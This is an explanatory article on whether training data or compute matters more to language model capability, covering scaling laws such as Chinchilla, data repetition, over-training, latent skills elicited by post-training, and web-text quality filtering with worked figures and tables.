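# Data versus compute in language model capability: how the pretraining distribution sets a model's latent skills

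## What is being compared when data is set against compute

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. Training a model takes a very large amount of text (data) and arithmetic (compute), and developers and researchers disagree about which matters more to what the model can do. If compute matters more, the organisations with the most chips will have the best models, whereas a developer with a better corpus can make up for a smaller budget if data matters more.

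### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token in a text, trillions of times over. For each prediction, it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. An optimiser then shifts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. Predicting the next token in a chemistry textbook or a computer program is hard without some knowledge of chemistry or programming, so pretraining builds these skills without anyone deliberately teaching them.

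Several further stages follow, and few developers describe them in full. An exception is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which documents every stage of a model family and the data used in each. The researchers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled web text, academic PDFs and other sources. They then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, still using next-token prediction but on text rich in code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. A short extra stage taught the network to handle long documents, which completed the base model.

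Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about 9 days. That split is a poor guide to the largest laboratories today. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was still small everywhere and that companies were racing to increase it (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*).

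### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a network with *N* parameters reads one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how every parameter should change costs about twice as much again, 4*N*. Over *D* tokens the total is

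$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twelve times as much. The rule is approximate because it leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the extra work that long inputs cause. It also assumes a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every token.

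### Three questions in place of one

Setting data against compute is a mistake because *D* is a factor of *C* in the formula. A developer who doubles the tokens and keeps the model the same size also doubles the compute, so a rise in scores could be attributed to either. The formula also doesn't depend on the content of the tokens, so training on two trillion tokens of spam takes the same compute as training on two trillion tokens of textbooks.

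There is a further catch in *D* itself. It can mean the size of the corpus or the number of tokens the network processes, and these differ whenever training makes more than one pass (epoch) over the text. Kaplan and colleagues had a corpus of about 23 billion tokens, but their standard run of 250,000 steps, at 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, processed about 131 billion, so it went through the corpus nearly six times. Compute follows the tokens processed. Variations on the 7-billion-parameter run show how many different changes hide behind the two words:

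| Change to the run | Distinct tokens | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Twice as much text | 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Same text, two epochs | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Same text, twice the parameters | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Different text, same amount | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |

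So it is better to ask how many tokens there are, which tokens they are, and how much compute the developer uses to train on them. The choice of tokens determines the pretraining distribution, which is the relative frequencies of the kinds of text in the data a model first trains on. Developers shape this distribution by removing documents, by changing the proportions of code, web text and other sources, and by repeating documents they think are good. The Olmo team made a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, and included some documents more than once.

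Studies that conclude either data or compute matters more have usually classified these quantities as one or the other with little explanation. For example, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a statistical analysis of 809 models. They calculate compute as 6*ND*, which includes the number of tokens, but count high-quality datasets among the proprietary advantages of particular developers. Their result therefore compares the combined effect of text quantity and network size with the effect of which text is used and everything else a developer does well. It does not separate the effect of more text from that of larger networks.

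The Olmo results offer an imperfect comparison between the choice of pretraining text and the amount of it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the rule gives it about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Olmo scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9, but lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 57.5 to Qwen's 67.3. A model trained on a smaller corpus can evidently still do well at mathematics. But the two models also went through different post-training, so the comparison can't show how much of either gap comes from the pretraining text.

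### Measuring data in units of compute

To compare a better corpus with a bigger budget one needs a common unit, and the field's unit is the compute multiplier: the factor by which a change cuts the compute needed to reach a given score. If the old recipe needs $C_{\text{old}}(s)$ operations to reach score *s* and the new one needs $C_{\text{new}}(s)$, the multiplier is

$$M(s) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

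In Amodei's example, a 2x multiplier lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He reports that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. James Betker, a former OpenAI engineer, argues in *Compute Multipliers* (2023) that a new dataset should be tested the same way as a new architecture, by training two models, identical except for their dataset, on the same number of tokens and comparing them.

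Loss on a fixed text is a natural way to compare architectures, but when the training text changes, it favours whichever corpus more resembles the test text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's site, therefore scored its models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. On that measure, the Pile, a deliberately varied corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did worse than an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The investigators attribute this to patents and code doing little for multiple-choice questions in English prose. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the corpora differently, so any data multiplier is specific to the skill being measured.

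The multiplier may also change with scale. If a better recipe shifts the whole curve of score against compute sideways by a constant factor, the multiplier is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a better recipe can also change the curve's slope, in which case a multiplier measured on small models is wrong for large ones.

### The claim that the dataset decides

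The first of the two claims to be tested is that the choice of data matters more than its volume or the compute used to train on it. Betker made an early and much-quoted version of this claim in a short blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He had trained generative models at OpenAI for nearly a year and noticed how alike the results were. He wrote that nearly every model trained on the same dataset, with enough parameters and training time, converges to the same point, and that large image generators of quite different design end up producing the same images. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else."

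The post contains no measurements, and its concrete examples are mostly about images. Its claim also depends on the qualifier "enough", because Betker is describing where training ends up when compute is no longer the constraint. He calls architecture and the rest means of delivering compute to the dataset. The claim is consistent with the view that, for any budget a real developer has, adding compute improves a model more than improving the text does. But if the post is right, compute alone could not give a model skills that its dataset doesn't support.

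In 2025, Beren Millidge put forward a version that is easier to test because it concerns rates of progress. Forecasters commonly split progress into growing compute and a remainder called algorithmic progress. Millidge argues that most of the remainder comes from better data. As Epoch AI presents his case, developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, tailored to the tasks they want models to do well, and they spend heavily on it (the data supplier Surge AI alone had revenue of over $1 billion). He also cites Phi, a series of small models that did well after training on synthetic text.

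Epoch AI finds the part about synthetic data most persuasive and adds an example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The same omission applies to much synthetic text, because a model wrote it, so some of what counts as better data is compute used earlier. Epoch AI is only partly convinced, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress.

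A long-standing compute-first view opposes both. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He was criticising researchers who build human knowledge into their systems, and it is debatable whether careful curation of text counts as doing that. Kaplan and colleagues found that language model loss falls smoothly with scale, which they defined as parameters, data and compute together. They trained on a single corpus, so their experiments did not test the effect of changing which tokens a model learns from. When they tested their models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in step with loss on the training corpus. That favours the compute-first view, at least for loss, which averages over all tokens and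 can hide the absence of a particular skill.

Mertens and colleagues make the modern case for compute. Between the first and last periods they studied, the compute of the top-scoring models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, whereas efficiency gains shared across the field amounted to a factor of 7.5. These figures are observational, so if a developer uses its best text for its largest runs, the regression would attribute the benefit of that text to compute. They also find that, after adjusting for release date, models from the same developer can differ in efficiency by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so data could still have a large effect.

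A controlled experiment avoids the first problem, but so far only at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes a 12.0x multiplier to public corpora and 3.7x to model recipes between 2019 and 2025. These figures are for training at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 8,400 times less compute than the 7-billion-parameter run above. The researchers suspect that data quality matters less in larger models, and much of the dispute depends on whether they are right.

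### Latent skills and the claim about post-training

The other claim is that post-training elicits skills the base model already has rather than creating new ones. Its best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches format. If so, the pretraining distribution limits the skills that any later training can elicit.

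A latent skill is an ability that the base model rarely shows by default but that sampling, prompting or light training can bring out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can get the same score when simply asked, whether the skill is latent or absent. Stronger evidence comes from sampling many answers to each problem, or rewording the prompt, without changing the weights. If correct solutions then appear more often than guessing would explain, and the prompt did not reveal the method, the model already had the skill. If neither method works, one can train the model briefly and test it on new problems. A jump in performance after too little training to have taught the skill suggests that it was latent.

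Donoway and colleagues make "too little" precise. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example *i* just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Excess description length (EDL) measures, in bits, how much generalisable information training put into a model's parameters. Suppose two models both start at a loss of 3 bits per example and finish at 0.5 after 100 examples. One drops to 0.5 after a single example, for an EDL of 2.5 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, for an EDL of about 125 bits, fifty times as much. Memorising random labels gives an EDL near zero, because nothing learned that way helps on fresh examples. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to real models, reports that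 elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a different measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a few altered parameters, so all these kinds of evidence can be compared on one scale. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They decline to name a length at which adaptation stops being superficial because they see no principled place to draw the line. The difference between a latent skill and an absent one then becomes a matter of degree.

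The test also can't rule out that a skill was latent. Finding a short program that works shows that it was, but nobody can compute the shortest program, so a failed search may only mean that the searchers missed it.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a result that bears on both claims. Fine-tuning on just 29 worked reasoning traces brought out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. By the light-training test, the skill was latent in the large model but not detectably so in the smaller ones, which suggests that the skills a model gains in pretraining depend on its size as well as on the text. However, these models had already been instruction-tuned, so the skill may come partly from that post-training.

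## How training tokens, model size and repetition trade against each other

Since *C* ≈ 6*ND*, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. In the first influential advice on this choice, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and by early 2022 the biggest dense models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but most of them had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

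In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) traced Kaplan's advice partly to how his team had measured short runs. An optimiser takes large steps early in training and small ones near the end, on a schedule set in advance. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run and read the loss partway through to estimate how a shorter run would have done. At that point the optimiser has not yet taken the small final steps, so the loss is higher than it would be on a schedule of the right length. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more tokens than they did, and the number of tokens needed seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does.

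### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a formula now named after Chinchilla, the model they went on to train:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and the corpus grow, but more and more slowly.

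Researchers still use this method widely, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, but the constants in the original paper were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, inferring each model's loss from its dot's colour, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original optimiser had stopped too early.

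| Fit | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The calculations below use the refitted constants. These are less precise than their digits imply (the standard error of *B* is 1,293), but they agree with the two other methods in the original paper, neither of which used the formula. An *E* of 1.82 means that even an ideal predictor would typically give the actual next token a probability of about 16%. Doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by 22%.

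To find the best split of a budget, substitute *D* = *C*/6*N* into the law and set the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. This gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

So at the optimum, 1% more parameters lowers the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

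The exponents come out at 0.51 and 0.49, which means that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

Suppose a developer has a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, close to the optimum for its budget, and now gets ten times the compute:

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
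| Starting point | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| Parameters only | 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
| Tokens only | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 0.160 | 0.066 | 2.044 |
| Both equally | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 |

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Growing parameters and tokens together would reach the parameters-only loss with 6.4 times the starting compute rather than ten. Growing only one of them also limits how far the loss can fall. With 200 billion tokens, the loss can't fall below 1.970 however many parameters are added, and balanced growth reaches that loss with about 56 times the starting compute.

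Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion against DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. This was the only such comparison at large scale, and the text mixture and optimiser also changed slightly. Even so, the gap is hard to explain without the extra tokens.

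### Why developers train past the optimum

Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter, because the law minimises only training compute. Running the model takes about another 2*N* operations for every token it reads or writes, and a popular model processes a great many tokens.

The earlier example run, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, has 286 tokens per parameter and a predicted loss of 2.065. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 19.6 billion parameters and 384 billion tokens, using 4.5 × 10²² FLOP instead of 8.4 × 10²². The smaller model takes 1.9 times as much compute to train but about 64% less per token to run. On these numbers, the savings offset the extra training compute once users have put about 1.5 trillion tokens through the model.

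This is over-training, a slightly misleading name, since the loss is still falling when training stops. Here it uses five times as much text as the compute-optimal run, so a developer who wants cheap models needs far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. (The runs behind the law ended at 500 billion tokens, so its predictions for trillions of tokens are extrapolations.)

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows how quickly training tokens per parameter increased. GPT-3 used 1.7 in 2020. Meta's small Llama models used 143 in the first generation, 286 in the second and about 1,875 in the third, released in 2024.

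### Token counts in 2025 and 2026

Some developers of open-weight models still publish their token counts. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports training on over 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages, then about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality and hundreds of billions from long documents. The previous generation was trained on 18 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion tokens for its smaller model and 33 trillion for its larger one. The compute column below is 6 × active parameters × tokens.

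| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | over 35 trillion | about 1,100 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion active) | 32 trillion | 113 (2,460 per active) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 (673 per active) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

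The DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 experts and uses six of them for each token, plus a block that all tokens share. Compute depends on the active parameters, while capacity to store knowledge also depends on the total. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, so it's not clear which parameter count to use when comparing V4-Pro with their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. By total parameters, V4-Pro is almost exactly compute-optimal, though this may well be a coincidence.

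The two DeepSeek models are close to a controlled test of size, because they trained on nearly the same number of tokens with largely the same setup. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as Flash and used 3.9 times the compute. By DeepSeek's own measurements, the base models score almost the same on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems (92.6 for Pro, 90.8 for Flash), and on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks (87.5 and 86.9). The gap is much larger on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions (55.2 and 30.1), and on another test of facts stored in the parameters (62.6 and 33.9). The extra parameters seem to have mostly helped the model retain facts from its training text. Some of the other scores are near the maximum, which could hide a gain in reasoning, but scores on MATH, a harder mathematics test, were far from the maximum and rose only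 from 57.4 to 64.5.

Token counts are not quite comparable between developers, because each splits text into tokens differently. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion training tokens for a model whose vocabulary includes tokens that span several words. Other developers' tokenisers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed laboratories have generally not published parameter counts, token counts or the makeup of the corpora for their leading models. Outsiders can't tell how far past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters these models were trained, or how often text was repeated in training. DeepSeek releases its weights but names no specific datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

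### What a repeated token is worth

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. A developer who has run out of new text can still raise *D* by making more passes over the old text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this works by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of a web corpus for up to 1,500 epochs.

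Their formula treats each new pass over the text as worth a fixed fraction less than the one before it. Let *U* be the number of distinct tokens and *R* the number of repeats after the first pass. The repeated corpus is then worth as much as

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens, and *D*′ takes the place of *D* in the law. The constant *R*\*, which sets how fast the value fades, came out at about 15.

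Two passes over 2 trillion tokens are worth 3.93 trillion fresh ones, so the runs with "twice as much text" and "same text, two epochs" in the earlier table should perform almost equally well. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the corpus, or 93% of what the same number of fresh tokens would give. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times the corpus, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times the corpus. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) notes that beyond this limit, even infinite compute adds no effective data.

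The direct comparisons fit this well for small numbers of passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Four passes then became a common rule of thumb, although the experiments showed worthwhile gains up to about sixteen.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that when text is scarce, surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so most of the extra compute should go to more epochs rather than a larger model. In their test with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla scaling law gives, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than the model of Chinchilla size.

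The formula fails when the data is repeated too many times. It only allows the loss to fall or level off, but in some real runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss rose midway through training. These models had begun to overfit, memorising their training text at the expense of predicting new text.

### Training when compute is free and text is not

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, treat overfitting as a problem to fix. They ask how low the loss can go on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Most of their experiments use 200 million tokens of web text, so that they can train models far too large for the corpus. With ordinary methods, more passes and more parameters helped only up to a point, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They estimate that the best achievable loss with these methods is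 3.75.

Their first remedy was a form of regularisation called weight decay. At every update it shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero, which makes memorising harder. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2, about thirty times stronger. With this change and careful tuning of the learning rate and epochs, bigger models were better again, and the losses fitted

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

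where *N* is in billions of parameters. The constant 3.43 is the asymptote, the loss that an infinitely large model should approach.

They then tried ensembling, which means training several models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training text, then averaging their outputs. As the number of models with 300 million parameters grows, the estimated loss approaches 3.34, or 3.27 if each model makes more passes over the data with less weight decay. They estimate that no single model could reach a loss this low. One possible explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that each model learns different useful patterns and misses others. When both the number of models and their size grow, the estimated loss approaches 3.17.

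Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much text to match the loss of the regularised recipe, and 5.17 times as much to match that of the full combination. Both figures rely on extrapolating to infinitely large models, and the second extrapolates from values that are themselves extrapolated. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times the data. It used 7 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, or 35 parameters per token, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. Compute can clearly substitute for missing text, but it takes a lot of compute to do so.

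An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, which distillation into a single model avoids. Eight models of 300 million parameters generated text together, and a new model of the same size was trained on this text mixed with the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distilling a single model into a newly initialized model of the same size also helped.

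The gains carried over to benchmarks, with the best ensemble beating the best model without extra regularisation by 9% on average across three simple question-answering tests. The researchers also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished base model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on mathematics tests, whereas a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which is probably too generous because they improved the batch size for the small dataset but kept the original settings for the large one.

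It's uncertain whether any of this holds at the scale of real models. The multiplier stayed above five at every corpus size tested, but the largest corpus had only 1.6 billion tokens, about 20,000 times fewer than DeepSeek used. Curves fitted to the four corpus sizes imply that the multiplier stays roughly constant at larger scales.

### How soon the text runs out

Muennighoff and colleagues cite an early forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Corpora have since grown to more than 30 trillion tokens. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because much of the growth came from other kinds of text. Alibaba added synthetic text, and both Alibaba and DeepSeek stress their coverage of many languages. The supply of usable text also depends on how strictly a developer filters, so any exhaustion date is approximate.

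Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. Under the Chinchilla law, four times the compute calls for about twice the tokens, so the ratio of the text developers want to the text that exists would grow by a factor of about 1.9 each year. If a developer has already trained once on all the suitable text, making four passes would cover about two more years of growth, and reaching the 16-fold ceiling on repetition would cover about four. A fivefold gain in data efficiency, if it held at that scale, would add another two and a half years. These estimates are generous because they ignore over-training, which raises the demand for tokens, and the extra compute that the data-efficient methods need.

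Text will run short in some areas before others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as areas where it is already scarce. A developer may therefore be repeating its mathematical text while it still has plenty of unused web pages.

### What a count of tokens leaves out

All these formulas treat tokens the same, whatever text they come from. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web corpus and on program code, and found nearly the same split between parameters and tokens. That supports using the law as a guide to budgeting, but it doesn't mean the corpora are interchangeable. The best split may also depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a later study in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data.

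Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add data quality directly to the scaling law. Their data term is $B/(D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma})$, where *Q* is 1 for a clean corpus and lower for a corrupted one. If 10% of the tokens are corrupt, *Q* is 0.9. They were motivated by classical results on noisy data, which show that when a tenth of the labels in a yes-or-no classification task are wrong at random, the dataset is worth only as much as a clean one 64% of its size. They trained small models on translation and web text with seven levels of added noise, and the loss rose predictably as quality fell.

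Random noise is an easy case because it harms every skill. Most decisions about a corpus concern clean text that helps with some skills and not others, like the patents and code in the Pile. A single *Q* can't represent which skills the text helps. A corpus of novels and a corpus of programs could have the same *D* and *Q*, and the law would then predict the same loss for a model trained on either, even though only the model trained on programs could write code.

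## What quality filtering gains, and how the gain changes with compute

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers discard most of a crawl before training on it. The main public source is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from its pages up to the end of 2022 and cut them down to a training set of 3.8 trillion, called DCLM-Baseline. DCLM fixes the model and training recipe at each of five scales, so differences in score come from the text. Newer studies still start from its pool and compare their results with DCLM-Baseline.

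### From a web crawl to a training set

A crawled page is full of menus, adverts and code, so a program first has to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text, which many older corpora used. Li and colleagues tried two other extraction programs, and both raised the average score on 22 tests by at least 2.5 points, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

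A language filter and a set of rules come next. The language filter uses a small classifier to estimate how likely each document is to be English, and drops the unlikely ones. One rule drops pages that repeat the same lines or phrases too often. Another requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of", which a list of product codes would lack. Together with some similar rules, these filters reproduce the recipe of an earlier dataset called RefinedWeb.

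Deduplication removes copies. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash condenses each document's short word sequences into a fingerprint and treats documents with matching fingerprints as duplicates. Li and colleagues also tested a Bloom filter, which keeps a compact record of text it has already processed. Models trained on data deduplicated by the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other.

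In the last step, a classifier learns to tell good examples from ordinary crawled pages and then scores every document. DCLM's good examples are answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, plus synthetic instructions and responses. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, but it beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each document was useful. Depending on the details of this step, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU.

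Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran DCLM's code on a random sample of the crawl and measured how many tokens survive:

| Filter | Share of raw tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| All rules together (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| Rules, deduplication and classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

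The first three filters often remove the same pages. If they acted independently, together they would leave only 6.4%, which is less than RefinedWeb keeps after applying extra rules. The English filter removes the largest share of the three, and much of what it removes is presumably good text in other languages. The full DCLM-Baseline is 1.6% of its pool rather than 2.1%, probably in part because a larger crawl contains more duplicates.

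A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mainly from this set, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in more than their training data, but it suggests roughly how much compute a public filter could save.

### Quality depends on the target

Li and colleagues chose their good examples by trying candidates and keeping those that gave the best benchmark scores, so in effect they fitted the filter to the benchmarks by hand. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) explicitly fitted their filter to benchmarks. They argue that nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news article by quality without saying what the model is for.

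Mizrahi and colleagues' method, benchmark-targeted ranking, converts benchmark questions and 10 million sampled web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A simple classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of the sample, and its scores determine which tokens to keep from the whole pool. They used only the benchmarks' training questions, and a check with the test questions gave almost the same result, so leaked answers don't explain the gain.

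They trained over 500 models, fitted scaling laws between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, and calculated compute multipliers from accuracy on ten standard tests. The main multipliers were 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data. The 2.1 combines results from two pools, with 1.8 on RefinedWeb text and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, where a language model has rewritten some of the pages. Both pools had already been through a language filter and cleaning rules before the "unfiltered" baseline was taken, so the 4.7 measures the value of only the final selection step.

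The average hides very large differences between tests. These are the multipliers over no further filtering on the RefinedWeb pool:

| Selection method | Ten-test average | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | PIQA (practical tasks) | WebQuestions (short facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.6 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Matched to 39 other tests | 3.1 | 13.5 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
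| Matched to these ten tests | 4.7 | 17.9 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.3 |

A multiplier of 0.5 means that filtering doubled the compute needed. Text selected to match the 39 other tests worked very well for school science but worse than no filter for practical tasks. Selecting text to match a single test made the trade-off more extreme. A model trained on text matched to PIQA scored 82.6% on PIQA but 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Matching to MMLU gave 53.0% on MMLU and 74.1% on PIQA.

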